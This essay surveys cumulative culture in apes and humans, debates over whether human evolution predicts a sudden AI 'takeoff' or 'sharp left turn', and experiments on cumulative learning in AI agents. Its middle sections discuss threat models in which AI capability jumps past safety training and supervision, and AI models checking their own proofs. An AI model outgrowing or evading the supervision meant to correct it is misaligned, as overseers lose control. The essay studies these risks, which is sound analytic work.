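Several of these have clear parallels in animals. A chimpanzee that learns from its elders how to crack nuts has inherited an acquired character, and whale songs that pass between groups don't follow lines of descent. Morgan and Feldman identified the scope of variation as the key feature. Morgan told ASU News that animal cultures and the other forms of inheritance can accumulate changes, but they run into constraints and stop, while human culture "just keeps going."

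### New phenomena and nested goals

Maxime Derex distinguishes between refining the use of known natural phenomena and recruiting new ones. A toolmaker refines a known method by finding a better angle for striking flakes, but recruits a new phenomenon by heating the stone beforehand or gluing the flake to a handle. The pigeons' routes and the weighted wheel improved only by refinement.

Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, also distinguish "tall" evolution, a long series of changes to one tradition, from "wide" evolution, an increase in the variety of traditions. They argue that only human culture has moved from bounded to unbounded evolution. Recruiting a new phenomenon widens a culture and gives people something else to refine. Colagè and d'Errico link this recruitment to modular learning, since someone who combines adhesive, stone and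 wood has to learn about each. They leave open whether either process is unique to our species or whether Neanderthals and others shared it.

Calling human culture open-ended describes the fact that it keeps producing new kinds of solution, but doesn't explain it. The description is still useful because it adds innovation to what a proposed mechanism must account for. Accurate copying can keep a good flake design in use for a million years, but it doesn't explain how people came to attach flakes to sticks. A theory that explains only how people preserve skills is therefore incomplete, even if preservation is necessary.

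Open-endedness is also hard to observe, because an unlimited process and a very slow one with a distant limit look the same for a long time. An observer a million years ago, counting about a dozen new traits in more than 2 million years, could reasonably have concluded that human technology had nearly stopped developing. The same caution applies to chimpanzees, because their known archaeological record covers only a few thousand years.

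Morgan does propose a mechanism, suggesting that animals may struggle to imagine long sequences or subgoals, which would limit how their cultures can develop. His example is making breakfast for his sons. Fetching the equipment, cooking and serving are separate goals, each with its own steps, and people can keep adding further levels. This counts as an explanation because researchers can measure how well an animal handles nested goals without looking at its technology. It also fits Sterelny and Hiscock's point that toolmakers learn intermediate goals more than movements.

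But chimpanzees seem to manage some nesting. At Goualougo, they open a tunnel with the stout stick and fray the end of the stem, both as steps towards fishing. If people simply handle more levels, the difference is one of degree, and it is unclear why it should remove the limit altogether. No one can keep an unlimited number of steps in mind, so people practise a procedure until it takes little thought, divide work among specialists and store information in tools and writing. Some of what makes human culture open-ended may therefore come from earlier culture, which would make it hard to find by testing individuals one at a time.

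## Arguments from human evolution to the pace of AI progress

Some people who forecast AI progress argue that AI could quickly go from modest ability to far beyond human ability, because human ancestors became far more capable than other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards. Others reply that humans became more capable for reasons that don't apply to AI.

Both sides call this transition "takeoff", and even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

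### A small change in the brain

A common version of the argument for a jump in AI ability starts from brain size. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have few known differences in design, yet humans have landed on the Moon. Developers can enlarge an AI system much faster than evolution enlarged the brain, so AI ability might jump too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the fast-takeoff view, puts little weight on size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky writes that the fourfold difference "tells us very little", because most of what separates the two species is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. If enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have got there much sooner, since organs can change size quickly. His own argument appears in a later exchange, Yudkowsky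 and Christiano (2021), and runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans can do many things that chimpanzees can't, including things for which nobody's ancestors were selected, such as building a nuclear plant.
2. Natural selection produced this difference by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee.
3. So some small changes to the design of a mind bring very large and general gains in ability.
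4. AI developers may find a change of this kind.
5. AI may therefore improve suddenly, without a long period in which it is almost as capable and almost as useful.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a 2025 restatement in the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to a nuclear reaction. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The physics hardly changes, but a reaction that would have died out now keeps growing.

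Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, more efficient brains would have shrunk, since a smaller brain could have done the same work. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. He accepts that this doesn't show how much more valuable it became.

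The first two premises are fairly secure, but the third follows only if the gains belong to individual minds. No lone human could build a nuclear plant. Herrmann and colleagues found that two-year-olds did no better than chimpanzees on a battery of physical tasks. Brains also nearly tripled in size during the Lower Palaeolithic, when tools changed very slowly. Most of the visible gain came much later, when people had more knowledge to build on. This is compatible with a threshold, but the runaway growth may have been in culture, and it isn't obvious what would play culture's role in AI.

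It is also unclear how to convert evolutionary time into AI development time. Yudkowsky treats the last 10,000 years as very short by evolutionary standards and suggests that the equivalent for AI might be a month, or even an hour. The fossil record can't settle which conversion is right. If one human generation corresponded to one new AI model, for example, 10,000 years would correspond to 400 or 500 models.

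### What natural selection was favouring

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI progress will be continuous. His reply to the example of chimpanzees and humans has these steps:

1. Natural selection gradually improves whatever it is selecting for, but other traits can change abruptly.
2. Chimpanzees were not mainly under selection for designing technology or accumulating culture.
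3. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at both, because selection had left easy gains unused.
4. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they will take easy gains as these become available.
5. The usefulness of AI should therefore grow fairly smoothly, even though human technological ability did not.

Boyd and Richerson's start-up problem supports the second step, because better copying would have brought apes little benefit before there were complex skills to copy. Christiano makes the related point that a group may gain a great deal when its members pass knowledge on, but natural selection acts mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from informing the next generation.

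In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that AI could develop differently from human intelligence, not that it will develop smoothly. Our ancestors weren't selected for general ability either, but for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. He accepts that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but thinks they could still come across a design that suddenly generalises much more widely.

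He also doubts that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology usually has even 10 per cent of its impact. His examples include Amazon and Bitcoin, neither of which had a predecessor with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its success. These examples are weak evidence about ability because customers tend to settle on one winner, so a shop with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas might have been nearly as good at selling books and still have failed.

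### Ngo's test and Shah's answer

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo thought that Christiano's reply depended on two claims. He was roughly 50 per cent confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30 per cent confident that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

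For the first claim, he considered three explanations of why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching.

| Main reason other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The skills are of little use without better general and social abilities | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| Natural selection did not directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's reply holds |
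| They are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | Some abilities could arrive quickly once others are in place |

Ngo supports the first explanation with Lewis and Laland's work on copying accuracy. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the skill can be expected to last for twice as many generations. He infers that culture becomes abruptly more useful as a species makes fewer copying errors.

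The arithmetic is right, but the threshold is higher for longer skills. With two learners per expert, a two-step skill persists if learners copy each step with 71 per cent accuracy, whereas a twenty-step skill requires 97 per cent. A species whose copying steadily improved could therefore sustain longer and longer skills without any single jump, although the maximum length would grow faster as accuracy approached 100 per cent.

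The second explanation fits Christiano's reply best. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. Ngo points out that altruism faces similar obstacles and still evolved in many animals, perhaps starting among relatives. But he gives the second explanation the highest credence, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

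Ngo doubts the second claim partly because AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early versions. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Even developers who know what they want may be unable to specify it in training and have to reward whatever is easiest to measure.

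If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. One reader therefore asked why Ngo wasn't 85 per cent confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo answered that he was evaluating a reply to a reply, and that with each level he became less sure that people were arguing about the right thing. He had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

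Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo had tested the wrong claims. He wrote that simple changes to an ape-like ancestor obviously existed, or humans would not have evolved. He argued that the target of selection matters instead. Even if developers were as poor at improving designs as natural selection, Shah would expect fairly continuous progress as long as they judged AI systems by their usefulness.

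He compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity and learns the algebra quickly because of earlier practice with mathematics. A graph would show a jump in the physicist's ability in algebra but not in physics. The physicist hadn't studied algebra earlier because they were trying to learn something else, not because they had overlooked it.

Ngo then framed the disagreement as a thought experiment in which somebody bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, always choosing those that seemed to be getting closest. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

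The models of cultural evolution, in which copying can improve smoothly while the number of skills a group retains changes sharply, give each of them some support. A breeder who tested monkeys one at a time would see steady gains in copying, but might be surprised by what a group of them later achieved. Testing whole groups would give the breeder a better chance of predicting the change. Similarly, developers who judge each AI system by its own usefulness may learn little about what many systems could accumulate together.

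### Culture as the source of the jump

If culture explains most of the human advantage, individual intelligence need not have increased sharply. Chimpanzees learn poorly from others and have little accumulated knowledge to learn, and each deficit tends to preserve the other. Our ancestors overcame both as their cultural skills and stock of knowledge grew together.

A language model starts with the vast written record people have left. Developers have therefore had a reason from the beginning to improve how well models learn from that record, and the record will grow at roughly its usual pace until AI adds much to it. On this argument, AI would not repeat the human experience of gaining both the ability to learn from culture and the culture itself.

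Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, nobody can gain by crossing it again. He replied that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past it, since people can't transfer whole skills from one brain to another as AI systems might. He recognised that the first 1 per cent could still be worth more than all the rest, but asked why, in that case, the printing press seemed to bring even greater gains than speech or writing. This is a fair objection to the idea of a single step, although many other things changed in Europe after printing.

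Quintin Pope developed the cultural explanation further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI ability that leaves safety training behind. His argument has four steps:

1. In other animals, what individuals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and only genes pass on improvements.
2. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned, and because brains learn far faster than genes change, progress sped up enormously.
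3. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale.
4. The cause of the human jump is therefore absent from AI development, so the human case is no evidence that AI will jump.

To estimate the speed-up, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates. Evolution makes one update per generation. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters lasting culture, that leaves 120,000 cultural updates for each genetic one, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

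The figure depends on two guesses: the share of learning that lasts, and the assumption that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. If only one part in 10 million lasted, culture would still be about 120 times as fast as genes, so the conclusion that culture can outpace genes is much more secure than the exact figure. But the calculation raises a difficulty, because chimpanzees also pass on some of what they learn. If even a tiny share is enough to outpace genes, their technology should also have developed quickly.

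### Why only one species took off

Jan Kulveit raised a similar problem in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Many animals pass information to the next generation without genes, through parental teaching, imitation, conditions in the womb or structures such as beaver dams. Since so many ways of doing this have evolved, Kulveit doubts that the first species to do it gained a huge benefit.

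He adds that about 10 per cent of neurons in certain areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. He concludes that monkeys have plenty of capacity to learn by imitation. This is the weaker part of his case, because having such neurons doesn't make an animal a good imitator. When Dean and colleagues tested capuchins with a puzzle-box, the monkeys showed no tendency to repeat what they had seen others do.

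Pope answered that other species' channels for passing on knowledge already carry as much as they can. These channels give each generation a fixed advantage over what it would have with genes alone, whereas the advantage from human culture can keep growing. This matches the distinction between having traditions and accumulating them, and it explains why chimpanzees could pass on skills for thousands of years without visible progress. But it leaves open why human culture did not reach a similar limit. Transmitting more information may be part of the reason, though Pope's calculation doesn't show that it is the whole reason.

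Kulveit suggests that culture may differ in kind from a larger flow of information. Culture lets many brains search for solutions at once, and the search continues after each brain dies. To show how such a process might start suddenly, he imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits works as a magic spell. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on the string long before anyone came across it. If culture began in a similar way, human evolution would provide more support for sudden change in AI.

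Kulveit doesn't claim that this is what happened. He mainly argues that Pope can dismiss the human case only if he knows what caused it, and that nobody does. Later evolution has also obscured the evidence. People may be good at learning from others because culture already existed and favoured those who were, just as chihuahuas are docile because people bred them to be. Stout and Hecht (2017), who study brain evolution, similarly write that comparisons between species are "ill suited to explain unique events".

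Steven Byrnes took up the dispute again in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He holds that open-ended progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the better ones, and keep building on those. In his view, Pope explains only how ideas are produced and passed on. Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge which of their ideas make sense.

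This useful correction fits the experiments on people and pigeons. The people building wheels made progress by keeping the faster arrangements, whereas the pigeons averaged their routes, which requires no selection and soon stops bringing improvement. Open-ended progress seems to depend more on selection.

Byrnes thought that the AI models publicly available in early 2025 lacked the full combination to any significant degree, but he left open whether unreleased models were already acquiring it. He expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and preferred to imagine a designer who builds humans, leaves for 100,000 years and is surprised by what they have done. *A lens on the sharp left turn*, a later essay, concludes from this story that the danger depends largely on how closely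 people supervise a system as it learns.

### From explanations of apes to forecasts about AI

Each explanation of why apes lack cumulative culture has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Explanation for apes | Counterpart in AI | What progress might look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They lack a mechanism, such as know-how copying | A new design or training method | A jump when somebody finds it, which would be hard to date in advance |
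| They have too little general capacity | Larger models and more computing power | Mostly gradual, with thresholds on some tasks |
| They lack the experience that builds the relevant skills | Better training data and more practice | As fast as developers can supply suitable data |
| Their groups are small and poorly connected | More AI agents that share results | Dependent on how well agents share and check their work |
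| Natural selection gave accurate copying little reward | Developers who reward it directly | Gradual, if they measure the right abilities |

These counterparts are loose, and several explanations could be true at once. AI may also already have any mechanism that apes lack, since a computer can reproduce a long sequence of steps exactly. In that case, the ape evidence would be no reason to expect a further breakthrough. If apes instead lack capacity, AI progress still might not be smooth. Steady growth in capacity could produce a sudden success, as Cantlon and Piantadosi's letter sequences illustrate.

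The population explanation raises the question of how much adding agents would help. Yudkowsky thinks designing minds better would help most, then making them larger or faster, then adding more of them, because no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. He was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled an economy in which people can quickly copy human minds that run on computers. Yudkowsky doubts that even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would understand linear algebra. That is plausible, but it shows only that sharing skills is not enough for minds like theirs. AI agents that can already do advanced mathematics might gain much more from sharing skills.

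Henrich's model suggests that adding learners has diminishing returns. The gain per generation depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, so each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69β, where β measures how widely learners' results vary. Going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 would therefore help no more than going from 10 to 20. However, the model assumes that everyone works on the same skill, and agents that divided up a problem could do better.

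### Exact copies

Apes lose skills because learners copy them badly or never have the chance to learn. Developers can copy an AI system's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, without error. In Henrich's formula, this removes α, the typical shortfall between a learner and the expert. A group of any size would then improve, provided its members' attempts vary and they can tell which is best. According to some explanations, living in small, isolated groups holds apes back. Such groups would no longer prevent progress, although more agents could still speed it up.

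Exact copying has a drawback, because copies of one system are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose that *n* agents each estimate a quantity, that each estimate has an error variance of σ², and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent, averaging across 100 agents reduces the variance to 1 per cent of σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance only to 50.5 per cent, and adding more agents can never bring it below half. Averaging improved the pigeons' routes partly because different birds strayed in different directions. A thousand copies of one AI system may make similar errors, and so contribute less than a thousand independent researchers would, unless developers find ways to make the copies differ.

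### Starting from human culture

The first human ancestors who copied well had little to copy. AI systems don't face this start-up problem because training on human culture, which for the first language models meant large collections of text, gives them a stock of knowledge that no ape has had.

AI systems can start from the knowledge people have already accumulated, which is a strong reason to doubt that they must repeat the human path, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth. A system could improve steadily at absorbing what people know, and its pace of progress could then change sharply once it could reliably add to that knowledge. We can't infer from the ape evidence when this would happen, because no ape has started with a comparable stock of knowledge.

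Writing contains far more explanation than a finished stone flake does, but it still leaves out some of what skilled people know. An AI system might have to learn that through practice or by watching people at work.

### Learning that doesn't have to die

Pope acknowledges that developers usually train each new AI model from scratch, which looks wasteful, but he notes that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If every model uses *k* times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/*k* + 1/*k*² + …, or 1/(*k* − 1), of what the newest one uses, which is about 11 per cent when *k* is 10. Even perfect reuse of all that earlier training would therefore give far less than a 100,000-fold speed-up.

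Pope accepts that fast takeoff could still happen in other ways. AI systems might contribute more and more to AI research, and progress might speed up sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either route to cause a smaller jump than culture did for humans, and to let people experiment with safety measures along the way.

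His calculation also leaves out what a system learns after training. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A person would remember the explanation in the next conversation, but GPT-4 started a new chat without it. A model used this way may have millions of conversations and lose what it learns in each one, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

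A system that kept these lessons and shared them among all its copies would remove a bottleneck much like the one in Pope's account of human evolution. The gain would depend on how much there was to learn from ordinary use. It would also depend on whether the system could tell good lessons from bad ones, because copies that shared everything without checking it would pass on errors as accurately as discoveries.

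## Cumulative learning in artificial systems

Language models learn to predict text from an enormous quantity of human writing. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that this makes them good at passing culture on but not at adding to it. They compare the models to print and libraries, which give people access to what others already know. They think innovation comes from acting on the world, working out how it behaves and revising that understanding when it proves wrong. If they are right, even a model trained on everything people have written might not improve on it.

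### Drawing a circle with a teapot

To test the claim, Yiu and colleagues gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models a series of problems, such as how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a round-bottomed teapot, which can be traced; and a stove, which would not help. They also asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

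| | Chose the associated object (%) | Chose the useful object (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The weakest model scored far below that on the useful objects, so its errors were systematic, presumably because of the association between rulers and compasses. But OpenAI made both the weakest and strongest models and released them only months apart, which suggests that the difficulty is not inherent to language models. GPT-4 scored clearly below the adults. It also scored 9.3 points below the children, but that gap could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 5.3 if the two scores are independent.

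The task also does not test invention, because the answer is always one of three objects provided. In a second line of work, the same group studied something closer to discovery, using a machine that lit up when certain blocks were placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting with the machine, but the language models, which received the children's observations in words, did not produce the right rule.

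Yiu and colleagues also tested two systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. These systems also did poorly, even after practice with every type of rule the machine could follow, so acting on the world was not enough by itself.

### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) extended the argument from libraries to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and loses most of the detail. Farrell and colleagues think large models do something similar to text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues wrote that making the models bigger would not turn them into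 intelligent agents, though they saw no reason in principle why some future artificial system could not be one.

Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, restated the view in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue on statistical grounds that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that the same trade-off affects anything genuinely new.

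Dependence on other people's knowledge can't distinguish models from humans. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace human achievement to communities of knowledge whose members benefit from much that they don't personally know. By that standard, a mathematician also draws on thousands of predecessors. Whether a model is a cultural technology and whether it can innovate are separate questions, and the second has become much easier to answer.

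### Proofs that were not in the training text

On 26 October 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and later that month both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979.

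Valiant's conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that some of the plus signs in the permanent are minus signs in the determinant. Mathematicians have a fast way to calculate the determinant. The new proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that in more than forty years, nobody had proved a lower limit that grew faster than *m*² log *m* for a table with *m* rows.

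An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found its proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People helped with the presentation, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's proof appeared less than four hours later and used a different approach. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

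In a commentary on the ratchet effect, Sahin asked whether language models would add anything significant to it or only repeat existing knowledge. In mathematics they have added to it by finding proofs that no person had written, which a system that could only retrieve and rephrase would not have done. Even if these proofs recombine known ideas, so do many human inventions, and Mesoudi and Thornton count recombination among the marks of human culture.

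The proofs don't show whether imitation alone is enough, because companies train their current models first on text and then by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check. Yiu and colleagues had already described reinforcement learning as closer to truth-seeking than text prediction is, and they couldn't tell how much of GPT-4's better score came from people rewarding its good answers. Their broad conclusion that language models are not innovators no longer holds for the systems companies now build, but their narrower suggestion that text and images may not be enough by themselves could still be right.

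A rough calculation shows how much reward training might contribute. Suppose that a proof has 100 steps and that a model trained only on text gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 37,600 attempts. If reward training raises its accuracy to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in three attempts. But if a checker rejects each bad step as it occurs, even the first model needs only about 111 attempted steps to finish the proof. Real proofs are harder, because Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it helps complete the proof. Researchers could measure the contribution of reward training directly by testing a model before and after it, with the same checker and the same computing time.

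The proof checker Lean can't verify that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis proof, Anthropic left that comparison to AI models, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it. People supplied the language, the checking program and the mathematics the models learned from, and the models did much of the remaining quality control.

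Cumulative learning involves a series of innovations, and a single proof, however good, is only one. To study accumulation, researchers have built smaller systems where they can follow learning over several generations or rounds.

### Agents that watch their predecessors

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of cumulative learning in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the simplest of three tasks, an agent had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to visit goals on a grid in the right order while seeing only the few squares in front of it. In the third, it had to find a short route through cities whose positions were partly hidden.

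Each new agent shared its world with the best agent of the previous generation. It could see what its predecessor did, but it earned nothing for copying. Its view of the predecessor also faded. In trial *k* of *K*, counting from zero, the chance of seeing the predecessor at any given moment was

1 − *k*/(*K* − 1)

With five trials, the chance would fall from 100 per cent to 75, 50, 25 and finally zero. The agent therefore had to manage alone in the last trial, and the next generation could learn from what it did.

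Cook and colleagues tested cumulative learning across generations of agents in two ways. In one, the agent's network stayed fixed and each generation stored what it learned in a temporary memory. In the other, each generation trained a new network from scratch. Both kinds of chain generally did better than a single agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, after only one generation of learning from a predecessor, new networks outperformed a network that had trained for as long as five generations.

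Sasaki and Biro's pigeons also met this stricter standard, perhaps for a similar reason, since lone pigeons and lone networks both tend to settle too early on whatever they learned first. When Cook and colleagues reset part of a lone network during training, it improved as well. Some of the benefit of generations therefore comes from starting afresh, even without others to learn from, although combining resets with learning from others gave the best results.

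The comparison for the route task with temporary memory is weaker than the others. The single agent meant to have as much experience as the chain learned little in training, so Cook and colleagues could compare the chain only with an agent trained on shorter episodes.

The designers gave the agents a good deal of help. They chose the fading schedule, and their program picked the best agent of each generation as the model for the next. In the temporary-memory version, they also had to teach agents to learn from others, using a tutor that could see the hidden information but made deliberate errors. Agents explored too little when the tutor was too accurate, because they came to rely on it, and never learned to make use of others when it was too erratic. The best level of accuracy was higher on the grid task, where following another agent is difficult.

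The gains also levelled off on at least one task. New networks learning the route task passed the five-generation comparison after two generations and improved much less after that. Improvement on this task is limited because a fixed set of cities has a shortest possible route.

### Check, store and retrain

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a loop for language models in which what the group learns goes back into its members. The group had four small models from different developers, with between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each round went as follows:

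1. A generator produces mathematical problems close to the limit of what the group can solve.
2. The models solve them independently.
3. Every other model checks each solution, and a single rejection is enough to discard it.
4. The models rank the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
5. Once 1,024 checked solutions have built up, each model trains on them.

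Averaged over four benchmarks, the models gained 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points and finished 2.9 to 6.5 points ahead of the best method Zhuang tried for improving a model without a group. The gains were very uneven. The smallest model went from 34 to 70 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but only from 3.0 to 4.9 per cent on AIME24, a much harder contest. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the gain there is about half a problem.

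Zhuang then removed one part of the loop at a time.

| Version | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full loop | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without ranking by quality | 47.8 |
| Without retraining | 45.5 |
| Without checking | 37.8 |

Before this training, the four models averaged 41.5 per cent. Without checking, they ended up worse than they began because they were training on their own mistakes.

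Agreement among the checkers is only a proxy for correctness, and it is less reliable when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 40 per cent of solutions are correct, and that each of three checkers approves 80 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the checkers make mistakes independently, all three approve a wrong solution 2.7 per cent of the time, and about 7 per cent of the solutions the group stores are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, three checkers are no better than one, and 36 per cent of stored solutions are wrong. This difference may partly explain why Zhuang's mixed group improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of similar models.

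Even the mixed group reached a plateau, well short of a perfect score. The cause could be the small size of the models, the kind of problem the generator produced, or a loss of variety as all the models trained on the same solutions, which Zhuang mentions as a risk. The designer supplied the problem generator, the unanimity rule and the retraining procedure, and chose mathematics because its answers are clearly right or wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about fields where a group can't check its work so easily.

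### A world where only notes survive

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation with no assigned task. Twenty agents, each run by a language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They eat to gain energy, which they can also give away or steal. They can reproduce, and they live for at most 100 steps. They can also write short texts, which stay on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. The language model never changes, so anything a population learns can last only in these texts or in messages between agents.

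The researchers ran each set of conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| Condition | Average survival of the population (steps) | Artefacts per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: scarce food, one step of history, readable artefacts | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Twenty steps of history | 755 | 2.8 |
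| Twenty steps of history and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Artefacts that nobody could read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. A longer history seems to have overloaded the agents, whereas written notes let them keep information without processing all of it at every step.

To trace how artefacts built on one another, the researchers had another language model identify the earlier texts that each new one reused or referred to. The standard condition produced the longest chains. In one, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed plan that drew on separate maps of food. Chains stayed short when agents couldn't read existing artefacts, which was almost inevitable because they couldn't build on texts they couldn't see.

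*TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulated when populations faced moderate scarcity, had limited memories and could read what others had left. The evidence for readable artefacts is the most direct. The case for scarcity is weaker because the condition with plentiful food also had the longer history, so it can be fairly compared only with the other long-history condition. The longest line of descent averaged 175 links in the standard condition and 102 with plentiful food, but the well-fed populations died out much sooner. Dividing survival by links gives roughly one link every ten steps in the standard condition and one every four with plentiful food. By this crude measure, the well-fed agents built on earlier work faster but had less time to do so.

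It is also doubtful that the artefacts improved the agents' performance. Populations that couldn't read them survived longest, perhaps because their agents had less to process. The researchers measured the texts' complexity by features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, which are poor guides to usefulness. Some artefacts clearly helped, such as path markers that later agents followed to food. But Mesoudi and Thornton's third criterion requires improved performance, which growing families of documents don't establish.

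The agents also did not have to invent the kinds of document they wrote, because the underlying model had learned about wikis, constitutions and manifestos from human writing. One agent wrote a "collaboration wiki" at step 30, well within the lifetime of the first generation. These documents were therefore more like latent solutions than products of a long history on the grid. A transfer experiment would be a better test of cumulative learning. Researchers could give new populations the artefacts from step 100, 1,000 or 2,000 of an earlier run, and give others none. If the later collections helped newcomers survive longer than the earlier ones did, the knowledge in them would have improved.

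It is unknown whether the lines of descent would have kept growing, because the simulation stopped at 3,000 steps, capped the length of each artefact, and did not let texts change the physical world. An agent could write a plan for a granary but not build one. The researchers suggest letting artefacts alter the environment, which would give agents new things to improve.

### Who decides what to keep

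The gains were clearest in systems whose designers had built in a way to select what was passed on. Cook and colleagues' program ranked agents by their rewards, and Zhuang's rule discarded any solution that one checker rejected. In *TerraLingua*, the agents themselves decided which texts to extend, and the texts multiplied without a measured benefit to survival. The three systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Zhuang's results without checking also suggest that selection matters. A good next experiment would start with a selection rule set by the designers and gradually let the agents choose instead, to see whether they keep improving.

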